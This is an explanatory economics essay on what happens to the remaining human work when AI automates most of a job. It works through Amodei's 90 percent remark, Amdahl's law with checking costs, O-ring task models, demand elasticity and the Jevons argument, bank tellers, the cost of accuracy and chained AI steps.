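# When AI Does 90 Percent of the Job: What Happens to the Work That Remains

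## The 90 percent claim and the terms needed to test it

AI agents are AI systems that use tools, such as files, a browser or a code editor, to carry out multi-step tasks with little guidance along the way. In some professional jobs, most of all in software engineering, they now do much of the work that used to fill the day, and people do the rest. Economists and AI developers disagree about what will happen to these jobs. The remaining work may grow until it fills the day again, with each worker getting far more done, or the job may shrink so that employers need fewer people for it.

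Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the hopeful case at a press briefing on financial services in New York on 5 May 2026. If you automate 90% of a job, he said, everyone does the other 10%, and that 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", which makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the remark and his caveat that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under unusual strain can behave in unexpected ways. He also said that companies can do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with what they have, which "requires creativity".

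In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, contrasts the remark with a rival reading. He describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents. The lawyer may use the time to understand the client's aims and test a strategy, the service may get better and cheaper, and more people may buy it. But if AI takes over 90% of lawyers' work, they might instead have less to do, and the profession would need fewer of them. Either outcome could follow, so the 90% figure alone isn't enough to predict which one will.

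### How Amodei's position has moved

Amodei had already made this argument in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what could go right with AI. He wrote that as long as AI is better at only 90% of a given job, the other 10% makes people "highly leveraged", raises their pay and expands until it employs almost everyone. In the long run, though, he expected AI to become so broadly effective and so cheap that the argument would no longer apply, and the economy would need to be organised in some other way. The 2024 condition, "better at 90%", is slightly weaker than the 2026 condition, "automate 90%", because AI can be better than a person at a task while someone still has to start it, supply the context and look over the result.

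The warnings he is better known for came between the two statements. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, gives the fullest account of his reasoning and repeats the 90% argument, with farming as the example. Better ploughs made farmers faster at parts of the job. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over some parts entirely, and even with machines doing 90% of the job, farmers could do ten times as much of the 10% they kept. Finally, combine harvesters and tractors did nearly everything, farm employment collapsed, and people moved to factories and later to offices.

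He would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following that course to a comfortable end. One reason is AI's speed, and another is its breadth, since it is getting good at the same general abilities that displaced workers would take to their next job. He also thinks AI is moving up from the bottom of the ability range, which would hit people who cannot easily retrain. His last reason bears most directly on the remaining 10%. Older machines had weaknesses that lasted a long time, and people found work doing what the machines did badly. AI companies measure what each model does badly, collect examples and train the next model on them, so a weakness may disappear within months. On this view the 10% is real but temporary, and workers who build a career on it are relying on tasks that AI developers are trying to automate.

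Lichtenberg treated the May 2026 remark as a change of story and suggested that either Amodei had changed his mind on new evidence or the alarming version had become a liability for a company dealing with a Pentagon lawsuit and regulators. The 2024 essay makes it more likely that Amodei has held both views for at least two years, because they describe different stages of the same process, and that he stresses one or the other depending on the occasion. He does seem to have changed his mind about how much protection people have once AI surpasses them. In 2024 he relied on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. By January 2026 he thought this logic starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, since even tiny transaction costs could make trading with a person not worthwhile.

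The May remark did not mark a lasting turn towards optimism. A month later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". On 25 November 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) again reported the five-year warning about entry-level work. Evidence from current jobs is relevant to the middle stage, in which AI does most of a job and people do the rest, but much less relevant to how long that stage will last.

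### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A *task* is one activity within a job, such as drafting a contract or approving an invoice. A *job* is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Employers group tasks into jobs partly by custom and convenience, and they can change the grouping. *Residual tasks* are those that people still do after AI has taken over the others.

*Automation* means that AI does the task and a person at most checks the result. *Augmentation* means that a person does the task with AI's help. Both words apply to tasks, and the effect on a whole job can look different. If software takes over a manager's scheduling and the manager prepares better for a difficult negotiation, the scheduling is automated, but someone looking only at the manager's output would see that AI has made the manager better at the job. Gans makes this point about his own work with fellow economist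 Avi Goldfarb. AI can therefore be said to "augment" an occupation even if it automates most of the occupation's tasks.

*Exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up substantially. Researchers typically estimate it by going through lists of tasks and judging which ones a language model could help people finish faster. The estimate shows where the technology might apply and doesn't predict what will happen to jobs. Gans adds that an average can hide the structure of the work. Two occupations may have the same exposure score even if AI could take over a few tasks completely in one and help a little with every task in the other. People in the first occupation would likely keep some whole tasks, while people in the second would stay involved in every task.

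A *bottleneck task* limits the output of the whole job however well the other tasks are done. Operating is a bottleneck task for a surgeon, since faster paperwork adds no patients once the theatre is full. Economists model jobs whose tasks depend on each other in this way with the O-ring model, in which doing one task badly lowers the value of all the others.

For now every job seems to have some residue, meaning work that AI does not do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports Peter McCrory's finding that no job in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, has all its tasks handled by Claude. McCrory is Anthropic's head of economics, and his finding is based on how people used one company's model up to mid-2026. It does not establish how large the residue is in any given job,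 which depends on what one counts.

### 90 percent of tasks, of time or of output

Suppose a 40-hour-a-week job has ten tasks, nine of which take two hours each and one of which takes 22. If AI takes over the nine small tasks, it has automated 90% of the tasks but only 45% of the working time, and the worker can do at most 1.8 times as much work. If instead one task takes 36 hours and the other nine share the remaining four, AI that takes over the large task has automated 10% of the tasks but 90% of the time. A count of tasks, which most exposure scores start from, can therefore greatly overstate or understate the time saved.

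Shares of output are an even looser measure. Suppose a programmer still writes 100 lines of code a day by hand, and an agent adds 900 lines that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of the code but has saved the programmer no time. The percentage doesn't show whether the extra lines are valuable. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's week. If it takes 12 of 40 hours and AI does 90% of it, the week's work shrinks by 10.8 hours and the engineer becomes about 1.4 times as fast.

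Anthropic's own code has been the test case for this confusion. Amodei had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and later said that this was "absolutely true" at his company. The AI safety group Redwood Research disagreed in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. The answer depends heavily on which code is counted, and Amodei softened his statement to "many teams" shortly afterwards. Redwood Research also thought that, even where the figure was correct, engineers' output had risen less than it suggested. The share has kept rising since. In January 2026, Amodei reported that models wrote all or almost all of the code for some engineers at Anthropic.

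Amodei drew this distinction himself in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to notes published by Stellar Moments, he said that models first write 90% of the code, then all of it, then handle 90% of software engineering tasks from start to finish, then all of those, and only after that does demand for software engineers fall by 90%. He put the gain in total factor productivity (output relative to all the inputs used) at Anthropic at roughly 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, at a time when some of its engineers wrote no code at all. Those figures are ten months old and the field moves quickly, but they show how large the gap between steps can be.

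The tenfold gain in the May remark follows only if the 90% refers to working time. If the remaining tasks took a tenth of the week, a worker can do ten times as many of them in a full week. But if they were a tenth of the items on a list, or produced a tenth of the output, they may have taken half the week.

### Amdahl's law and the cost of checking

Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law in the same exchange. It comes from computer engineering, and in words it runs as follows: when you speed up one part of a process, the part that you did not speed up sets a ceiling on the gain. Let *p* be the share of the original time that the improved part took, and *s* the factor by which that part gets faster. Then

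speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* = 0.9 and an *s* so large that the improved part takes practically no time, the result is 1/0.1, or 10. This is Amodei's figure, and it is a maximum, reached only if the 90% done by AI takes none of the worker's time.

In most professional work it costs something, because somebody has to read the contract or test the code before it goes out. Call this the *checking cost*, *c*: the human time needed to review and correct AI's work, as a share of the time needed to do that work by hand. Checking then takes 0.9*c* of the original time and the residual tasks take 0.1, so that

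speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9*c*)

The table works this out for a job that used to take 40 hours, of which AI takes over 36.

| Checking cost *c* | Residual tasks (hours) | Checking (hours) | Total (hours) | Speed-up | Share of the worker's time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 10.8 | 14.8 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 18 | 22 | 1.8 | 82% |
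| 1 | 4 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 90% |

If checking takes one tenth as long as doing the work by hand (*c* = 0.1), almost half of the gain is lost. At *c* = 1, checking takes as long as doing the work, so there is no gain, and above 1 the worker would have been faster without AI.

The last column matters for the other half of the remark, that the 10% expands to fill the whole of people's work. That happens only if checking takes no time. At *c* = 0.1, a worker who fills a 40-hour week with residual tasks and checking spends about 21 hours on the tasks and 19 on checking. Once *c* passes one ninth, checking takes more of the week than the residual tasks do. Someone whose job was one tenth judgement and nine tenths drafting may then mainly review drafts, rather than spend the whole week on judgement as Amodei's remark implies.

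Checking also reduces the gain from further automation. Amodei's January essay describes a machine that makes widgets while people only load the raw material. If loading takes 1% of the effort of making the widgets by hand, workers can make 100 times as many. Nobody inspects the widgets in this example. If someone has to inspect them and *c* = 0.1, moving from 90% to 99% automation raises the speed-up from 5.3 to 9.2, and even full automation reaches only 10, because the limit is 1/*c*. Once 99% of the work is automated, reducing the effort of checking raises productivity more than automating the remaining tasks.

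The formula leaves out the time a person needs to instruct the agent, which would add to the total time just as checking does. It also uses one average *c* for work that may include some tasks that are easy to check and others that are nearly impossible to check without redoing them. Finally, it assumes that the residual tasks take four hours both before and after automation and are done to the same standard.

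### More cases or better cases

The last assumption is the one people are most likely to break on purpose. A lawyer with 32 free hours can take on more clients or give existing clients more thought, and the speed-up formula measures only the first. Suppose the lawyer keeps the old caseload and *c* is 0.1. Checking takes 3.6 hours, which leaves 36.4 hours a week for strategy and talking to clients, up from four. The lawyer handles the same number of cases per week but spends about nine times as long on strategy and client conversations for each one.

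Gans and Goldfarb call the resulting gain in quality the focus mechanism. Here, *focus effect* means the gain in quality on residual tasks when workers spend the time freed by automation on them. Its size is hard to predict. The ninth hour with a client surely adds less than the first, and some jobs, such as approving standard invoices, have little quality left to gain. But the effect could be large where the residual task is a bottleneck for the value of the whole service. A study that counts only finished cases per hour would show no improvement from it.

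An employer can also decline both uses and cut hours or staff. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework on AI and jobs describes the same choice as Amodei's remark about companies, which is whether to use AI to produce the same output with fewer people or more output with the same number. Anthropic (2026) urges firms to decide in advance what they will do with freed-up capacity instead of defaulting to job cuts. Amodei expects that the market will produce both outcomes and that steering companies towards the second may gain some time.

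At a speed-up of 5.3, ten lawyers could handle the work that used to need 53, so about two could handle the old caseload to the old standard. To keep all ten on staff and busy, the firm has to find more than five times as many cases, put the spare hours into better service, or do some of each. How many more cases arrive depends on the *demand elasticity*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Amodei also cited Jevons's argument that demand can grow by more than enough to offset the speed-up.

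## Economic models of pay and headcount after partial automation

The speed-up formula treats a job as the sum of its tasks' hours, so removing a task removes its hours and changes nothing else. Most forecasts built on exposure scores rest on the same assumption. Economists call tasks *separable* when automating one has no effect on the value of the others. In a job made of ten separable four-hour tasks, automating each task saves four hours, no matter how many others are already automated.

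In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas and a co-author argue that the value of each task in a job almost certainly depends on the others for most real jobs, because the output is acceptable only if the worker gets every step right. For example, a programmer whose code only partly works has not delivered a program. If they are right, a forecast also has to account for how automating some tasks changes the value of the rest.

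### Tasks that multiply

Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) set out the main alternative to the additive model. The theory is named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Production consists of *n* tasks. A worker's quality at a task, *q*, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Output is proportional to all the *q*s multiplied together. If there are ten tasks and workers do each at 0.95, the product keeps about 60% of its full value. At 0.99, it keeps about 90%. In this model, a firm can't make up for poor quality by assigning more workers of the same quality to a task.

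Multiplication also makes the tenth task worth more when the other nine go well. Raising the tenth from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.035 of the product's full value if the other nine run at 0.90, and 0.082 if they run at 0.99. Kremer used this to explain why firms put people of similar skill together. In 2015 the economist David Autor applied the same reasoning to machines, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). He argued that when automation makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

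### The focus effect in numbers

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, put a worker with limited time into Kremer's model. The worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and the quality of a task done by hand is *a* times the hours spent on it, where *a* is the worker's productivity. With the time split evenly, each task has quality *ah*/*n*, and output is (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. Now machines take over *k* of the tasks, each at a fixed quality *θ*. The worker spreads the same *h* hours over the remaining *n* − *k* tasks, so

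output = *θ*^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Let *m* be the machine's quality as a fraction of the worker's old quality on the same tasks. Dividing the new output by the old one gives

gain = *m*^*k* × (*n*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

The first factor is what the machines' work does to the product. The second is the focus effect.

If nine of a job's ten tasks are automated, the worker spends ten times as long on the last one, so the second factor is 10. If the machine matches the worker's old quality (*m* = 1), output rises tenfold. At 90% of that quality, output is about 3.9 times its old level, because the small losses on the nine tasks compound. The job produces more than before as long as the machine's quality on each automated task is above about 77% of the worker's.

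The tenfold figure depends heavily on how quality grows with time. In the formula above, doubling the time doubles the quality. If quality grows only with the square root of time, ten times the hours make the last task about 3.2 times as good, so the gain falls to about 3.2-fold and the break-even point rises to 88%. The table compares these versions with the additive model, in which workers use the freed hours to handle more cases at the old standard.

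| Tasks automated, of ten | Additive model | O-ring, machine matches old quality | O-ring, machine at 90% of old quality | O-ring, machine matches, square-root returns to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 12 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 19 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 39 | 21 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5 | 25 | 11 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The middle rows of the third column are not a forecast, and automating half of a job will not make a worker 32 times as productive. The number comes from doubling the quality of each of the five remaining tasks and multiplying those gains together. By the same arithmetic, a worker who doubled their hours without any automation would produce 1,024 times as much.

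The table also shows that output peaks when six tasks are automated. By then the worker spends 2.5 times the original hours on each of the four remaining tasks and does each one 2.5 times as well, so a machine that only matches the worker's original quality would do the seventh task worse than the worker does. Automating a ninth task raises output only if the machine does it more than 2.5 times as well as the worker originally did. An employer that automates 90% of a job therefore either has very good machines or has another aim, such as saving on wages.

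### What the tenfold gain depends on

When AI automates nine of ten tasks, the O-ring model and Amdahl's law both give a tenfold gain. Under Amdahl's law, the worker handles ten cases at the old standard, while in the O-ring model the worker handles one case and does the last task ten times as well. The two outcomes are worth the same if quality is proportional to time and only one task is left. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the worker does better to take on ten cases, provided that ten cases exist.

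Quality may also have a ceiling. In Kremer's version, *q* cannot exceed 1, so a worker who already does the last task at 0.95 can improve the product by about 5% at most, however many hours automation frees up. Gans and Goldfarb's version has no such limit, which suits strategy or research better than work that is either right or wrong.

Multiplication is only one way in which tasks can depend on each other. In an O-ring job, doubling the quality of any task doubles output, however poor the others are. Jones and Tonetti's model of automation across the whole economy treats tasks as complements, which can replace each other only to a limited degree. When they can barely replace each other, the scarcest task caps output, and excellent machine work on the other nine adds little.

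The model also doesn't cover what happens if AI speeds up the residual task as well. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) analyzes how people divide their time when they become more skilled at one part of a job. They spend more time on that part only if the tasks are substitutes. If the tasks are complements, each has to reach a certain level, and more skilled workers get there sooner, so they spend less time on that part. A lawyer with a good AI assistant for client meetings might then spend less of the week on clients.

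Gans and Goldfarb's model assumes that the worker spends no time on automated tasks. If checking the AI's work takes a tenth of the time those tasks used to take, 91% of the week is left for the last task, and the gain falls from tenfold to 9.1-fold. The same checking reduces the gain in the speed-up formula much more, to 5.3-fold, because the worker there handles more cases and so has more AI work to check, while the number of cases in Gans and Goldfarb's model stays the same.

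### Why firms automate in batches

In an O-ring job, the return on one machine depends on how many others the firm has. In the square-root version, suppose each machine costs half the value of the job's original output. If machines reach 85% of the worker's old quality, no number of them is worth buying. At 92%, one machine adds 0.48 times the original output, slightly less than its cost of 0.5, but four together add 2.3 and cost 2. A modest improvement in quality therefore takes the firm from automating no tasks to automating four at once.

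Gans and Goldfarb show in general that firms may have to adopt machines in bundles even when machine quality improves smoothly. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer (2026) found some evidence of this clustering in practice, as a step in a workflow is more likely to go to AI when the neighbouring steps do. A period in which models improve but jobs barely change is therefore weak evidence that jobs will stay as they are.

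### Pay

In the O-ring model, automating nine of ten tasks makes the remaining worker more valuable to the employer. If nobody does the tenth task, output is zero, so the value of the nine machines depends on the person who does it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure scores, which add up task-level risks, overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

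How much of that value reaches the worker's pay depends on how many other people could do the same task. Gans cites work by Autor and the economist Neil Thompson on this point. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with problem-solving and talking to clients. Fewer people qualify for that work, so pay may rise even as employment falls. If technology instead removes the most demanding part of a job, more people qualify, so pay may fall while employment rises.

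*O-Ring Automation*, a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, took Gans and Goldfarb's paper as one more reason to think that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. That claim goes further than their result, because pay can rise while labour's share falls if the owners of the machines gain even more, and because the result applies only while some task still needs a person.

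*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models total wages across an economy as the share of automated tasks rises from zero to one. At first, almost all the gain goes to labour. Later, total wages peak and then fall while output keeps growing, and the returns to capital rise at labour's expense. Before the peak, workers would see their pay improve and could not easily tell how close the peak was. Something similar may happen within a single firm. Gans notes that once full automation becomes credible, the employer has a better alternative to the worker, even if the worker's contribution is still growing, and pay becomes harder to predict.

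### Headcount and the elasticity of demand

More output per worker means fewer workers unless customers buy more. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives how much more. Suppose labour is the only cost, wages stay put and competition forces firms to pass all savings on to customers. The price is then the wage divided by output per worker. If output per worker rises tenfold, the price falls to a tenth. With a constant demand elasticity *ε*, customers buy 10^*ε* times as much, and each unit takes a tenth of the labour, so employment changes by a factor of

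10^*ε* / 10 = 10^(*ε* − 1)

At *ε* = 1 the two effects cancel and employment stays the same. At 0.5, customers buy about 3.2 times as much and employment falls to 0.32 of its old level. At 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much and employment rises to 3.2 times its old level. Imas's example of a calculator maker is the extreme case, with an elasticity of zero. Ten workers each make one calculator a day. When each becomes able to make ten, customers still want only ten in total, so the firm lets nine workers go.

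The assumptions about price matter almost as much as the elasticity. If pay doubles, the price falls only to a fifth of its old level. If the automated labour makes up only half of the price, and the rest is rent, insurance or materials, the price falls only to 55%. The table shows employment after a tenfold productivity gain, as a multiple of its previous level.

| Demand elasticity | Whole gain goes into lower prices | Pay doubles, rest goes into lower prices | Automated labour is half of the price |
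|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.25 |

In the last column, employment falls by three quarters even at an elasticity of 1.5, and keeping everyone would take an elasticity of almost 4. Whether an employer keeps the gain as profit or spends it on pay, the effect on headcount is the same, because the price doesn't fall. Higher pay for the people who stay therefore competes, to some extent, with more jobs in the occupation. The formula leaves out quality, which complicates this a little because a better service can attract customers without a fall in price.

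### Jevons's argument and its conditions

The optimistic view of headcount usually relies on an analogy with coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently raises total coal consumption. More efficient steam engines needed less fuel for each job, which made steam power cheap enough for many new uses, and those uses consumed more coal than the efficiency saved. In the terms above, the demand for steam power had an elasticity greater than one.

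Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applies Jevons's argument about coal to professional labour. He argues that AI makes professional services cheaper, so the market for them grows and employment grows with it, which he calls the Jevons employment effect (Fortune, 2026). In *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, Chang (2026) argues that cheaper legal services would likewise bring in more legal work and create new kinds of it.

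The analogy is imperfect because a more efficient steam engine still burned coal, while a legal service that is cheap because AI performs it may need very little of a lawyer's time. Demand for the service can grow a lot without much demand for the people. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore argues that an occupation will see a Jevons effect only if customers respond strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for the human part of the work. The first condition depends on customers and may hold for a long time. The second depends on how good AI gets, and Amodei's own account of AI developers training away their models' weaknesses is a reason to doubt that it will last.

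Even the first condition does not last. Bessen found that employment in American cotton, steel and car manufacturing grew for decades alongside fast productivity growth, then declined. In cotton textiles, output per worker rose almost thirtyfold in the nineteenth century and consumption of cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as much labour. The American industry weaving broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing employment since the 1950s to technology and changing demand rather than trade.

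His explanation is that people value different uses of a product differently. When cloth is expensive, people buy a first set of clothes and little else, so a price cut lets them afford many more uses. Once cloth is cheap and they already have clothes and curtains, a further cut sells little more. The elasticity of demand therefore starts above one and ends below it. A much lower price for wills, for example, would probably bring in many people who have none, but few people want a second will. Some professional services may have a great deal of unmet demand, and others may have little left. A tenfold fall in price could move a service from elastic to inelastic demand within a few years, a shift that took cotton a century.

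### Jobs with few tasks, and the last task in any job

Imas also considers the number of tasks in a job, which he calls its dimensionality. If AI takes over one of a job's twenty tasks, the employer still needs a person for the other nineteen, but automating the only task in a job eliminates the job. Employers will also try harder to automate jobs with few tasks. Suppose automating a task requires an investment of $10 million. The employer gains some extra productivity if the worker is still needed for nineteen other tasks, but saves the whole salary if that task is the only one left.

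For this reason Imas worries more about lorry drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on measures of exposure to language models. About three million Americans work as lorry drivers, and long-haul driving consists mostly of one task, moving the vehicle safely from one place to another. A consultant's job has at least seven or eight tasks, from data analysis to winning over a client's staff. The comparison is plausible, but an analyst can describe the same job as two tasks or as twenty. An employer can also end a job without automating its last task by giving that task to someone in another occupation.

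The same reasoning undercuts Amodei's remark. A job in which AI does 90% of the work has few tasks left, and the last one is the most worth automating. Suppose 100 people, each costing $100,000 a year, do a job of ten equal tasks, and AI takes over nine. If the firm keeps its output the same and cuts its staff to ten, automating the last task saves $1 million a year. If demand instead grows tenfold and all 100 people stay, spending their whole week on the last task, automating it saves $10 million a year, so the incentive to automate is ten times as large.

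A reader's comment under the essay by Imas concludes that displacement in O-ring jobs would be abrupt. Firms would wait until only one or two tasks remained and then automate the whole job, so workers would be "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". The model does offer workers some protection, because a person who spends the whole week on one task gets better at it. To match that output, a machine would need ten times the worker's original quality, or 3.2 times with square-root returns. An employer that saves the salary will settle for less, though it is unclear how much less. The last task may also be last because it is the hardest to automate, in which case firms could have a large incentive to automate it for years without being able to.

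### Bank tellers and cash machines

Economists have long used bank tellers to show that automating tasks need not destroy jobs. Cash machines appeared in the United States in the 1970s, spread quickly from the mid-1990s, and took over two of tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits. According to *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, and selling them other services. Both hopeful mechanisms, a shift to more valuable tasks and an expansion of the market, seem to have been at work.

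The growth in branches nearly offset the saving in teller labour. Thirteen tellers instead of 20, in 1.43 times as many branches, comes to about 93% of the original number. Cash machines removed only about a third of the teller labour in each branch, so the case is weak evidence of what happens at 90%. Power looms are a closer comparison. Bessen writes that they automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, while the number of factory weavers grew. That count leaves out people who wove by hand at home. Factory pay stagnated for decades before it rose sharply, because training and labour markets took that long to adapt.

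The number of tellers later fell. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 526,750 tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, 607,960 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, and 544,150 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. BLS's *Tellers*, updated in August 2026, gives a figure of 339,200 for 2025, which is 44% below 2007. While headcount fell, the median teller's annual pay rose from $22,920 in 2007 to $43,030 in 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

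BLS attributes the decline in branches to technological change. Customers who deposit cheques with a phone have less reason to visit a teller. Cash machines automated some of the work of tellers but left branches open, with plenty of other tasks for tellers to do. Online banking reduced visits, which gave tellers fewer chances to advise customers or sell loans, even though machines could not do those tasks well. The tasks that remain after partial automation can therefore disappear without anyone automating them.

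BLS projects that teller employment will fall a further 13% by 2035, partly because it expects newer cash machines to reduce demand for tellers by letting them concentrate on the most complex customer requests.

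## Which tasks stay with people, and why

Bank tellers kept the complicated requests because cash machines couldn't handle them. AI has fewer such limits, and ability is only one factor in who does a task. A firm may leave a task to a person because a sufficiently accurate AI would cost too much, or because the law or the customer wants a person. A firm may also give AI a task that a person does better, if AI already does the tasks before and after it.

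### The cost of near-perfect accuracy

AI becomes more accurate with more training data, larger models and longer training, but each addition helps less than the one before. Going from good to near-perfect can therefore cost far more than getting to good. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) build a model of automation on this pattern in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. In their model, a firm improves its AI until the next gain in accuracy would cost more than it saves in pay, and a person does the remaining work.

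Let *W* be the yearly pay that goes into a task, *d* the share of the task that AI could do in principle, and *r* the share of that part that AI takes over at a given level of accuracy. *K* is the yearly cost of building and running an AI that accurate. Then

cost = *W* × (1 − *d* × *r*) + *K*

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year on a task that AI could do entirely (*d* = 1). An AI that does 80% of the work costs $30,000, and one that does all of it costs $300,000. With the cheaper AI, the firm pays $20,000 for labour and $30,000 for the system, half of what it paid before. Full automation would triple its costs, so the firm automates 80% of the task and leaves the rest to people.

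Li and colleagues convert accuracy into hours by measuring how much uncertainty the AI removes. If a biologist has to identify an animal from 500 equally likely species, an AI that narrows the list to five has done 74% of the work on their measure, although a random pick from the five would be right only one time in five. The measure rests partly on psychology experiments from the 1950s, in which people's reaction times increased in proportion to the uncertainty they had to resolve. Applying that finding to professional work is a large extrapolation. The formula also has no separate term for the time a person spends checking that the right species is on the shortlist.

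To estimate the cost of accuracy, researchers trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations. On a yes-or-no task, a small configuration could replace 80% of the human work. A larger one, with four times the data and about 100 times the training computation, could replace 91%. When the model had to choose between 500 categories, the same increase raised the share from 35% to 75%. Simple tasks can therefore be mostly automated with relatively little data and computation, after which gains are small, while complex tasks need a lot of both before AI is much use.

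Li and colleagues then applied the model to 420 tasks that depend on vision, such as inspecting baggage. They surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the occupations about typical error rates, and used a language model to break each task into smaller decisions. The table shows how much of the visual work in these tasks, measured by pay, would be worth automating.

| Who shares one AI system | Fully automated | Partly automated | Not worth automating |
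|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole US economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is "often the long-run cost-minimizing outcome". The first row supports this, and the second mostly contradicts it. The rows differ because the cost of accuracy is largely fixed, so it matters less when many firms share it. In the example with the $100,000 task, full automation becomes cheaper once 14 such firms share one system. AI developers already sell the same general models to anyone, which is closer to the second row. However, Li and colleagues treat economy-wide sharing as an upper bound, and a firm with unusual records or rules may still have to pay for its own last gains in accuracy.

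Partial automation also lasts longer where a task has many possible answers. In the model, when firms in the same industry share systems, AI takes over 24% of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it through complete automation of tasks. Wildlife biologists spend 13% of their time on two visual tasks with more than 250 categories each, and AI takes over less than half of that time and fully automates neither task. All these estimates concern image recognition and hold wages and the price of computing constant, so they are better evidence for why partial automation lasts than for how much work would stay with people in, say, legal work.

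### One check for many steps

Li and colleagues compare the cost of AI and of a person for each task separately. Demirer and co-authors, who found that AI tends to take neighbouring steps together, explain why that comparison can mislead. When AI does several steps in a row, it can pass its work from one step to the next, and a person needs to check only the final result. They call such a run an AI chain. If any step fails, the person has to start the chain again, so the expected human time is

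time = (time to instruct the AI and check one attempt) / (the steps' success rates multiplied together)

Suppose an analyst writes a sales report in three steps. By hand, pulling the figures takes 30 minutes, reconciling two sets of accounts takes 8, and drafting takes 40. For each step, instructing the AI and checking one attempt takes 10 minutes. The AI succeeds 95% of the time at pulling the figures and 90% of the time at each of the other two steps.

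| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst does everything | 30 + 8 + 40 | 78 |
| AI pulls figures and drafts, analyst reconciles | 10/0.95 + 8 + 10/0.9 | 29.6 |
| AI does all three steps, analyst checks the draft | 10/(0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9) | 13.0 |

If reconciling the accounts were the only step, the analyst would do it by hand, because that takes 8 minutes and using AI takes 11. But doing it by hand in the middle of the process means checking the AI's work twice. Giving the AI all three steps takes the least time, even though the analyst is faster at reconciling. This would still be true if the AI reconciled the accounts correctly only 40% of the time.

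The result assumes that checking a whole chain takes no longer than checking one step. If the analyst needed 23 minutes to check a report whose figures nobody had looked at, the chain would have no advantage. The model also assumes that the person catches every failure, and how well people check AI's work is a separate question.

The order of the steps therefore affects how much of a job AI takes over. Demirer and co-authors compare two jobs in which AI always succeeds at half of the steps and succeeds only one time in ten at the rest. Each step takes five hours by hand, or one hour to instruct AI and check its work. In a ten-step job, a worker needs 30 hours if the steps that are easy for AI alternate with the hard ones. If the five easy steps come in a row, one check covers all of them and the job takes 26 hours. Both jobs would get the same exposure score. Their real example is teaching.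 A lecturer does research, slides and examples in one block of preparation that AI could do as a chain, while a tutor does similar activities in between answering a student's questions.

This protection weakens as AI takes over more of a job. If AI can do nine of the ten steps, the one hard step can interrupt the AI's work at most once. The job takes six hours if the hard step comes first or last, and seven if it comes anywhere else. Scattered human steps protect people most in jobs where AI can do about half the steps.

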